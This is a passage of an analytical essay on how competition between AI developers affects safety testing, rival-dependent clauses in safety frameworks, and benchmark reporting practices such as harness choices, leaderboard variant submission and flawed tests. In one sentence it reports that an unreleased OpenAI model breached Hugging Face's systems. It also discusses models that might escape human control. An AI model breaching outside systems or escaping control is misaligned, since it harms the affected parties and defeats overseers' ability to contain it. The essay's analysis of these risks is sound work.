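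Developers also release models in smaller steps than they did in 2023. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it treated the model as a small improvement on GPT-5, which it had already studied for three weeks. The time horizon had grown only from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 2 hours 40 minutes, so much of the earlier work still applied. METR also projected the trend six months ahead and judged that OpenAI's models would stay below the level it considered dangerous if the trend held. One careful evaluation can therefore cover several minor releases. But many small steps could add up to a large one without any of them getting a long test, and METR said it couldn't rule out a sudden jump. It also relied on statements by OpenAI that it hadn't independently verified.

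In a staged release, some of the testing happens after the first customers have access. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 as a preview before making it generally available. Counting only the days before the preview would understate the testing, but counting up to general availability would include days when some customers were already exposed to the risk.

Competition can encourage testing if customers want safe products. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, it advertised its "most extensive evaluation period yet", alongside a benchmark result within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5. The announcement is marketing and doesn't compare the number of days with those for earlier models. But a company wouldn't advertise its testing if it thought customers didn't care. Customers probably care most about faults that could hurt them, such as data leaks, and less about whether a model could help a stranger build a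 weapon.

The race could still be a cause. Anthropic has warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to its rivals, and the testing periods are short by the EU code's standard, whatever the reason. Competition probably gives some outside testers less time, but the evidence doesn't support putting a percentage on that effect or making any claim about total spending on safety.

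The timing of individual launches also doesn't establish whether a close race reduces safety testing. METR had two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with three for GPT-5, and OpenAI released the model the day after Google launched Gemini 3. But METR's access began on 4 November, two weeks before Google's launch, so the launch probably doesn't explain the shorter test. OpenAI may have hurried GPT-5.2, which would make it a better case. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's published reports on individual models, and none covers GPT-5.2. However, the list has no report on any company's model between November 2025 and June 2026, so the gap may reflect METR's own priorities. METR spent part of that time on a broader assessment of risks at AI companies.

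To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the same record for every model: when training ended, which tests the developer planned and which it ran, how many hours staff and machines spent on them, how far the model improved on its predecessor, and who asked for a delay. If testing periods are shorter because of automation, developers should be running more tests in fewer days. If they are shorter because each model is a smaller advance, they should lengthen again when a model is a large advance. If the race is responsible, developers should drop planned tests more often when a rival has just overtaken them than when they are well ahead, even for models with similar improvements. Developers already have most of this information and could give it to an outside auditor without revealing how they trained the models.

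## When do a developer's safety rules depend on what rivals do?

Several developers have rules that let them weaken a safeguard if a rival has released a similar model without it. Under such a rule, competition can affect safety even if the developer tests its model thoroughly and finds the danger in time. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organizations had published by October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons with rivals' models.

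These comparisons concern marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Absolute risk is the total. If one company's model already gives terrorists useful help, an equally helpful second model could have a high absolute risk but a low marginal risk.

### What five developers' frameworks allow

The table below compares five frameworks. For Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI, it describes the policies in force in December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies. Either company may have changed its rules since. For Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, the table gives the wording on rivals from version 3.0 of its framework, which may have changed in version 3.1, published in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version has a higher security standard for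 misuse risks but still relies on internal judgment, with little external accountability.

| Framework | Can a rival's conduct change a requirement? | Who decides, and what must the developer publish? | What stays fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Yes. OpenAI may reduce safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group. They must announce the change and share evidence that OpenAI is still more careful than the rival | Safeguards stronger than the rival's, and no meaningful rise in overall risk |
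| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Yes. Its promises to delay depend on its lead and on rivals' safeguards | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, plus the board and a separate trust if the comparison plays a major role. Anthropic must publish the comparison | Current protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons, and regular reports on absolute risk |
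| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Yes. It may lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security | Google DeepMind itself. The passages on rivals contain no promise to announce a change | A biology threshold that compares the model with a world without generative AI |
| Meta (as of December 2025) | Possibly. A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model | Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this test | A promise to stop developing a critical model if Meta can't reduce the risk |
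| xAI (as of December 2025) | Williams and colleagues do not list xAI among the companies with such a clause | No special procedure for comparing rivals | Numerical thresholds, though xAI says only that it "may utilize" them |

Most capability thresholds don't move when a rival releases a model. According to METR, OpenAI's lower biology threshold compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline. A rival's release therefore can't stop a capability from counting as dangerous, though it may change which safeguards the developer must have.

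Meta's threshold could work differently. Suppose two companies' models would each be enough to help someone carry out an attack. An attacker who lacked one could use the other, so on a literal reading neither model would be critical, even though the world would be safer if neither existed. Meta may not read its own rule this way.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's first safety framework, published in 2023, made no allowance for rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may then adjust its own requirements, but only if it meets four conditions:

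1. It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
3. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Normally, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. The clause can loosen either requirement, but only in the area where the rival has fallen short. OpenAI's stated reason, quoted by Williams and colleagues, is that a careless rival would raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

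The framework is slightly broader than the announcement because it covers rivals that "develop or release" such a system. OpenAI could therefore respond to a model that a competitor uses only internally. Outsiders would find it very hard to check whether that model existed or what safeguards it had.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a more general complaint, that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves the required level of assurance vague. If OpenAI hasn't defined how confident it must be that its safeguards are sufficient, nobody outside the company can say exactly how far it has relaxed them under the clause.

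In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems, the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement, so the April 2025 clause is the latest known wording, though the rewrite may change or remove it.

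### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but the commitment always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic said it would use it only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception and allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

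Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, made a much larger change by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry-wide measures are stricter, and Anthropic says that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the reason for considering rivals as a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic believes the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, so it worries about losing influence as well as customers.

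*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Williams and colleagues also work, reports a second justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Some evidence suggests this problem was becoming pressing. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." The timing also fits a less charitable reading, that Anthropic dropped the fixed rule just as it might have begun to constrain the company.

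Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of progress. What Anthropic promises then depends on its rivals:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
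| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor is close, and at least one such competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

Race pressure would be greatest in the last situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where it has made no promise, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so. But a company is always free to pause, and the purpose of a commitment is to make it pause when it would rather not.

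The promise to delay while ahead resembles the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If leads in automated research are as short and hard to measure as those in Epoch AI's index, Anthropic will rarely have "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, so the promise may seldom apply. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead, which gives it a reason to overestimate its competitors' models, whereas the old policy gave it a reason to underestimate its own.

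Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, most recently on 8 July 2026, without restoring the old pledge. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Version 3.4 clarified that the acceleration test in the threshold for automated research is not met if AI tools greatly speed up the work but overall progress stays constant or slows because other sources of progress have weakened. This makes the promises in the table less likely to take effect soon.

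### Does withholding a model protect anyone?

The marginal-risk argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with an attack, and a rival already sells a model with no safeguards. If all 100 know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it, another developer's safeguards would stop none of them, but would still cause delays and lose that developer customers.

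But if only 70 of them would find and use the rival's model, the second developer's safeguards stop the other 30. Removing those safeguards would raise the number who get help by 43%. Williams and colleagues doubt that every attacker would know which model was riskiest, and they point out that switching can be hard, particularly from a company's hosted service to a model that users must run themselves. Two models with different strengths can also be more dangerous together than either is alone.

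The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a model gives harmful medical advice, the damage depends on how many people use it, and a rival's equally bad model doesn't protect them. The argument is weaker still for models that might escape human control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping. A second model like it could double the probability of an escape, and the two might make each other more dangerous.

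Suppose five developers with equal numbers of users sell models with risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on a common scale. If every developer relaxes its safeguards until it matches the riskiest model on sale, all five end up at 10. The risk of an attack by someone who would have found the riskiest model anyway stays the same, but the total risk of accidents rises from 20 to 50. Each developer could still truthfully say that its model was no worse than one already available.

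If developers only match the riskiest model on sale, risk at least stops rising at 10. Suppose instead that each new release may be 10% riskier than the riskiest model already on sale, because everybody regards 10% as negligible. After ten releases, the riskiest model could reach about 26 (1.1¹⁰ × 10), which is 2.6 times the original level, and after twenty it could reach about 67. At the pace of the four best-known developers in 2026, ten releases would take under three months. The example shows how small steps can add up to a large increase that nobody would have approved all at once, although no framework grants a 10% allowance and developers wouldn't relax their safeguards with every release.

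### What would limit the slide?

OpenAI's fourth condition prevents this kind of leapfrogging, if OpenAI applies it properly. A developer that must stay more protective than its rival can't become the riskiest developer and give others an excuse to follow. In the example, a developer with a risk of 1 could still relax its safeguards until its risk was just under 10.

The condition applies to safeguards, though, not to the danger that remains after them. Suppose a rival's model would do 100 units of harm without safeguards, and its safeguards block 90% of that, leaving 10. If a more powerful model would do 200 units without safeguards, then safeguards that block 91% would be more protective than the rival's but would leave 18. Only OpenAI's third condition, on overall risk, would rule this out.

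That third condition depends on the word "meaningfully," but OpenAI's clause gives no number and no starting date for adding up the increases. If OpenAI compared each adjustment only with the situation just before it, ten increases of 10% could all pass. Measuring from a fixed starting point, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021 in its biology threshold, would make the accumulation obvious.

Anthropic relies more on disclosure and approval. If it believes that the industry's absolute risk is high but justifies going ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, its risk reports must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. It publishes these reports every three to six months, with some redactions. Anthropic also says it will admit when a model poses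 significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. This should help outsiders notice if risk gradually increases, but it doesn't cap the increase.

Comparison with rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better than its own, if doing so would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. It doesn't promise to delay a model to do this.

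Google DeepMind's wording from version 3.0 of its framework has fewer limits. It allows lower security where public models of similar capability are less secure, and the passages Williams and colleagues quote don't require the company to stay ahead of those models. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but still says that some safeguards have limited social value unless the whole industry applies them.

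### Objections and replies

All these limits assume that a developer can judge its rivals accurately. Williams and colleagues argue that it usually can't. It would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as it looks, that the rival's safeguards really are weaker, and that relaxing its own wouldn't add meaningfully to the total risk. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and they may exaggerate their models' abilities in public. Even a developer's own model is difficult to judge. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had worked out whether the model needed them. A company under competitive pressure also has a motive to think well of its own safeguards and badly of its rivals'.

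OpenAI could reply that it has promised rigorous confirmation, so it can't use the clause if it can't confirm the facts. This is a reasonable answer if OpenAI keeps that promise. But OpenAI's own leaders make the final decision, and the clause doesn't require an outsider to check the evidence first.

Other industries compare risks too, but usually in a way that protects the public. A principle in European transport regulation requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They find a closer parallel in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if others already do, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

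A developer might also face lawsuits. Williams and colleagues compare the developer to the owner of one of five asbestos mines that employed the same worker, where exposure at any two would have caused his disease. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable. A company that recognized a danger and installed a safeguard, then removed it because of a competitor, could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

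The sharpest dispute over Anthropic's new policy is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change within Anthropic, had expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published the day of the release, he wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post discussed an earlier essay on commitments of this kind, which promised to delay AI development "if needed." The commenter thought it would be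 odd to assume an unspoken exception for when other companies weren't delaying.

Karnofsky is right that the policy included the exception for rivals from the start. The critics' objection still has some merit, because a commitment that many people believe can influence what they do even if its text allows exceptions. Employees may join the developer because of it, and rivals may decide that they can be careful too.

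It is much less certain that a lone pause would make the world less safe, as Anthropic fears. In Gan's model of three racing labs, one lab's near-total restraint reduced the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. But the model treats the labs as equally careful, so it leaves out Anthropic's main worry, that the wrong company would take the lead. It also leaves out any safety research the pausing lab could no longer do. Anthropic's argument depends on how much its presence at the frontier improves other companies' behavior, and the company has an obvious interest in believing that the effect is large.

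### Has any developer used these clauses?

There is no well-documented case of a developer lowering a safeguard under one of these clauses, and Williams and colleagues gave no example in October 2025. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen." OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so its use of the clause should become public. Comparisons with rivals could influence decisions at Google DeepMind or Meta without outsiders finding out.

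Developers can also lower a requirement by rewriting the framework instead of using a clause in it. Anthropic loosened its commitments more through its February 2026 rewrite than it ever had through its old exception, and it did so because of what competitors might do later. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which makes it harder to ignore a rule quietly. But a developer that relaxes a safeguard under a clause in its own framework would presumably still be complying.

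By contrast, the most prominent recent decisions slowed development. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it made such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. OpenAI's clause requires it to confirm rigorously that competitors are less careful before it can relax any of its safety rules. That would be hard if it doesn't know what standards they apply, although a rival's released model is easier to examine than its training practices.

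## How does comparison with rivals change what counts as a good model?

A company can test a rival's released model to see whether it is ahead, but it has to choose the tests. A company that aims to lead has a reason to favor tests its models do well on, and to train its models to score well on them. Neither necessarily makes the models better for the people who use them.

### How a launch table is made

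When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a table of its benchmark scores next to its rivals'. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, has 40 rows and compares Astra with OpenAI's previous model GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models from Anthropic, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the 27 rows that include a rival's score, Astra leads in 21, ties in one and trails in five, which OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing.

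The other 13 rows compare Astra only with OpenAI's earlier model, or with nothing. Eight rows are labeled "internal", so outsiders can't easily repeat those tests. Gemini has a score in only eight rows, and Meta has no column, although its Muse Spark 1.3 beat Astra on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had an innocent reason for leaving two Claude models out of three life-science benchmarks, which is that the models refuse most of the questions. Those refusals might hinder a biologist or stop a terrorist, and a blank cell doesn't help the reader decide which matters more.

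Scores also depend on the test settings. Most models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI reports the best score at any level. On ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, it removed the six-hour time limit for its own two models, though it says this had little impact. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, it gave Astra extra instructions about writing clean code. Not every choice favored Astra, since the Claude Fable scores on ExploitGym come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards.

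A reader should also ask who ran each test and who paid for it. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that rivals' scores usually come from published leaderboards. But OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. Fortune (2025) reported that the funding became public only when OpenAI unveiled o3, which scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Customers would have wanted to know about the funding, even though it doesn't prove that the score was wrong.

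Even a published table can change. Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that several figures had changed within hours. Astra's rate of hallucinations, or false statements, fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some edits helped Anthropic by raising its scores on the medical benchmark. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, thought such late changes were normal.

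If OpenAI is right about the noise, several of Astra's leads mean very little. It beats the nearest rival by 0.7 points on BrowseComp, 0.7 on GPQA Diamond and 0.3 on DeepSWE.

### One model, two scores on the same day

The most striking number in the announcement was Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that built the benchmark, gives two results for Astra, 99.9% and 62.7%.

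The two results come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which determines what tools it has and what it remembers from one step to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface and lets each decide which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarizes a long session so that the model can continue. ARC Prize tested both at several levels of reasoning effort:

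| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored higher at no reasoning effort than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The adapter also cost less at every level. The table probably explains another change Forlini found. OpenAI's draft for journalists listed Astra's score as 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published version lists 99.9%, the result at high effort.

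In July, OpenAI had already argued against the Standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. It also discarded the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI considers the higher score more realistic because its products use both settings.

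That's a fair argument about what customers will get. ARC Prize also has a fair argument that only a shared interface allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. It now plans to publish both results, clearly labeled.

A comparison can mislead when it mixes results from different harnesses. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9%, from OpenAI's own harness, beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. A footnote discloses Astra's harness, but many readers missed the difference, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score, so OpenAI did not need the mixed comparison to show a large advance.

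A rival can also improve its harness, the software around the model. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, says that its own raised Claude Opus 5's score on this benchmark from 30.16% to 99.95%. If this vendor's claim about its own product holds up, Astra's wide lead over Opus 5 on the benchmark came largely from the harnesses, and a developer could take the lead without training a better model. Customers might still benefit, provided the developer sells them the same software.

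### How many problems make a lead?

Small differences between models can decide who claims first place. When OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that the company now had the highest score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. OpenAI reported 77.9%, compared with 77.2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

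OpenAI's model came first with 77.9% at a new, extra-high level of reasoning effort. At the ordinary high level, it scored 76.5%, behind Claude.

The 0.7-point lead amounts to 3.5 problems out of 500. A score's standard error measures how much the score would typically vary if someone drew a different sample of problems of the same size. For a score *p* on *n* problems, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 1.9 points for each of these two models. The lead is well under half of that.

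The calculation is a little too pessimistic, because both models faced the same problems and an easy set would help both. The comparison depends on the problems that one model solved and the other didn't. If there were 50 of these, a lead of 3.5 would correspond to a split of roughly 27 to 23, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about two thirds of the time.

Rankings also distort scores. When several models are about equally good, the top one probably got there partly by luck, so its score is probably too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size for 173 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They repeatedly drew random samples of the 500 problems, ranked the entries again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full set.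 They then scaled the result to account for the samples' smaller size.

The two tied leaders had scored 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimated that luck had added 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025. Seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points and so could have been noise, though some of them were surely real improvements. When the researchers grouped entries whose ranks they couldn't reliably separate, 13 were in the top group.

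The method treats the problems as independent draws from one large pool, which is only roughly true of software bugs. But in a check on 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The check used half of each benchmark's problems to choose the winner and the other half to score it again. A larger benchmark would also reduce the distortion, but halving it takes four times as many problems, which for SWE-bench Verified would mean 2,000.

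### Submitting the luckiest variant

A developer can add to this luck by entering a competition many times and keeping the best result. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by the company LMArena, users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. Each model's rating depends on these votes and the strength of its opponents.

Suppose a developer privately enters ten equally good variants of a model, and chance error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of the ten ratings will be about right, but the highest will on average be about 15 points too high. With two variants the excess is about 6 points, and with 27 it is about 20. With a 15-point advantage, voters would prefer the higher-rated model only about 52% of the time, but that advantage can change the rankings when the top models are close. According to Stanford HAI (2026),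 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another in March 2026.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether developers did this. They combined records of about two million votes on 243 models and collected a sample of live comparisons between January and March 2025, which let them identify models that companies were testing under false names. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Singh and colleagues found none from academic labs. The Arena let companies withhold the scores of variants they didn't release.

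To see how much a second entry could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so a 17-point gap is not unusual, and a second entry gives a developer another chance at a high score. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had been finalists for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from many entries, but they reported the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The live tests are better evidence, although there were only two.

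Singh and colleagues also found that training on the Arena's data made a model much better at the Arena's kind of question but little better at other tasks. When they raised the share of this data in the model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test closely matched to the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, so they had the most material for this kind of training, but it is unknown whether they used it that way. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to the organizers about its treatment. This gives them a motive to criticize the leaderboard, though anyone can check most of their arithmetic.

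LMArena rejected much of the criticism. According to The Decoder, it denied that submitting several variants automatically gives a developer an advantage, and said it tried to meet every developer's request for tests. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the Arena shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. LMArena also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing, because a company could still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and hide the rest.

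Both sides have a point, because a variant can win through luck or because it suits the Arena's voters. A lucky variant's rating will fall as new votes come in after the release. A variant that suits the voters will keep its advantage, and its developer will have chosen its product to please them.

Meta went further with Llama 4 in April 2025, advertising the Arena rating of an experimental version of its Maverick model customized to appeal to human voters. The public got a different version. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head comparisons, which according to The Decoder show long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. AiNews reports that when the Arena tested the public version, it ranked below older models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5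 Sonnet. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" them.

LMArena then tightened its rules. Under its September 2025 policy, it lists only generally available models and records changes of method in a public log. The availability rule prevents a repeat of Meta's maneuver, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from testing many variants in private and making the most popular one generally available.

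### A year of competing on a flawed test

Careful statistics can't fix a benchmark that marks right answers wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

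That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that fixed every bug correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%, not far above the 79.2% that the leading models scored in the study by Xu and colleagues. Near 84%, a higher score may mean that a model remembers the expected fix, which doesn't help a programmer with a new bug.

Developers competed on these problems throughout 2025. OpenAI published Codex-Max's score on the benchmark three months before the audit. By September 2026, OpenAI's launch table for Astra had six rows on coding, but none was for SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. The table includes no explanation for either omission.

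Other benchmarks have similar problems. Stanford HAI reports error rates of up to 42% on widely used evaluations. A developer that only wants to know whether its model can fix bugs has good reason to repair or replace a faulty benchmark quickly. But one that wants to show it beats its rivals needs a score they publish too, so it may keep using a faulty benchmark for as long as they do.

### Ahead in the rankings, behind in use

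OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that leading on benchmarks can distract a company from its product. For an August cover story, TIME's Alex Heath spent two weeks at OpenAI's headquarters and interviewed more than 20 people inside and outside the company. The Chinese technology site ifanr summarized the story in *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that its models had always led on coding benchmarks, but that the company had cared more about whether a model could solve problems in the laboratory than about how programmers worked. Programmers wanted a tool that could resume an interrupted task and draw on many files at once.

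Anthropic's Claude Code won many of those programmers. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) cites TIME's figures of more than $65 billion in annualized revenue for Anthropic and about $40 billion for OpenAI. "We clearly had some missteps as a company," Altman told the magazine. OpenAI then cut back side projects such as its video app Sora and moved people and computing power to Codex, its own coding tool. In July, it took in more revenue from businesses than from consumers for the first time.

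Brockman's account is convenient for OpenAI because he doesn't blame the quality of its models. It's also not quite accurate, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SWE-bench Verified until Codex-Max came out. Altman told TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in its products and in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The company had also taken on too many projects, a mistake that need not have come from paying attention to leaderboards.

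Consumers moved in the same direction as programmers, though. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to data from the research firm Apptopia in Fortune (2026). OpenAI's models led Epoch AI's index for most of the second half of that period. These figures fit TIME's account, in which a top ranking did little to keep customers. However, a falling share of a growing market can still mean more users, and Google can promote Gemini through its other products.

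### What public comparisons are good for

Without public comparisons, buyers would have little to go on besides each company's advertising. They would have had trouble discovering that the Llama 4 they could download was worse than the one Meta had advertised. People could see Astra's 62.7% because ARC Prize ran the tests itself and published every setting. Even a misleading chart is easier to catch when it includes numbers. PC Gamer pointed out that OpenAI, at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, drew bars of equal height for scores of 69.1% and 30.8%.

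Some buyers already treat rankings with caution. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) describes interviews with eight computer science researchers, all of whom distrusted leaderboards but still used them to narrow their options. They relied more on colleagues when they chose a model. Eight people are too few to represent the field, and a busy manager with no such colleagues may rely on the ranking alone.

Buyers can also consult several rankings that measure different things. The research company Prolific asked ordinary users to judge chatbots on qualities such as how clearly they answered and how well they followed a change of subject. According to BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users*, the top three were Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3 and Mistral's Magistral Medium. That order is quite different from the order on technical benchmarks. A company can't win all these rankings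 by training for one test, although it can advertise only the ranking it wins.

Close scores may push companies toward more useful work. Stanford HAI argues that because the top models on the Arena score almost equally, companies increasingly compete on cost, reliability and performance in particular fields.

### When a company's own users mislead it

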